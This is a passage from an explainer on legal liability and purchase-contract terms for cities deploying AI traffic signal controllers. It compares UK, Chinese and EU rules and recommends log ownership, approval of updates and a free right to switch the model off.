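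If courts treat learned controllers the same way, a city's best defence is a record showing that an engineer studied the model's limits, tested them and responded to alarms. A city that let the supplier choose everything would have no such study to show. Other states have different rules on when people can sue a public body.

British courts are reluctant to hold authorities liable for failing to make a road safer. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a council was not liable for failing to paint a warning on the road. Courts are more likely to hold an authority liable for a danger it created, and installing a controller that produces yellow traps looks more like creating a danger than failing to remove one.

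Chinese law requires the responsible body to pay compensation if it should have changed a traffic light in time but did not, and someone suffers a loss as a result. The provision may have been written with missing or outdated equipment in mind, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a single unsafe green signal.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. If the supplier withholds relevant evidence, the court can presume a defect. The directive does not cover time lost in queues. Whether the city is also liable depends on national law.

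### What a purchase contract should settle

Many of these disputes will depend on the supplier's records, so the city has to secure access to them before it signs. The contract should require the simulation results for the city's own intersections, as described earlier. It should also let the city publish the results of any trial, including failures.

The city should own the logs, be able to read them without the supplier's software and keep them for as long as people can sue. If the supplier hosts the model, it should have to hand over the logs within a fixed time after a crash, even during a dispute over payment.

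Updates should need the city's written approval, partly because they can have legal consequences. Under the AI Act, a change not foreseen in the original assessment can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. A city that makes such a change itself, for instance by retraining the model on local traffic, takes over the supplier's duties.

When a city turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one, the European Parliament and Council require the original supplier to help with documents, known failure modes and technical access. But the supplier does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A city could buy a cheap "optimisation tool" with that condition in its terms, connect it to the signals and become responsible for a model it cannot inspect. The contract should therefore name live signal control as the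 intended purpose.

European cities can also demand full high-risk compliance without revealing whether they are critical entities. The European Commission suggests this approach, which would protect a city if a court later adopts the broader reading of the law.

The city should be able to switch the model off at any time, for any reason, without charge. If the city pays by the hour of learned control, or owes a penalty for interruptions, the duty engineer has a reason to hesitate. If payment depends on average travel time, the supplier could earn more by making drivers on quieter streets wait longer. A fixed fee, with deductions for long waits and unexplained failures, avoids both problems. The fallback plan must keep working after the contract ends, even if the supplier has gone out of business.
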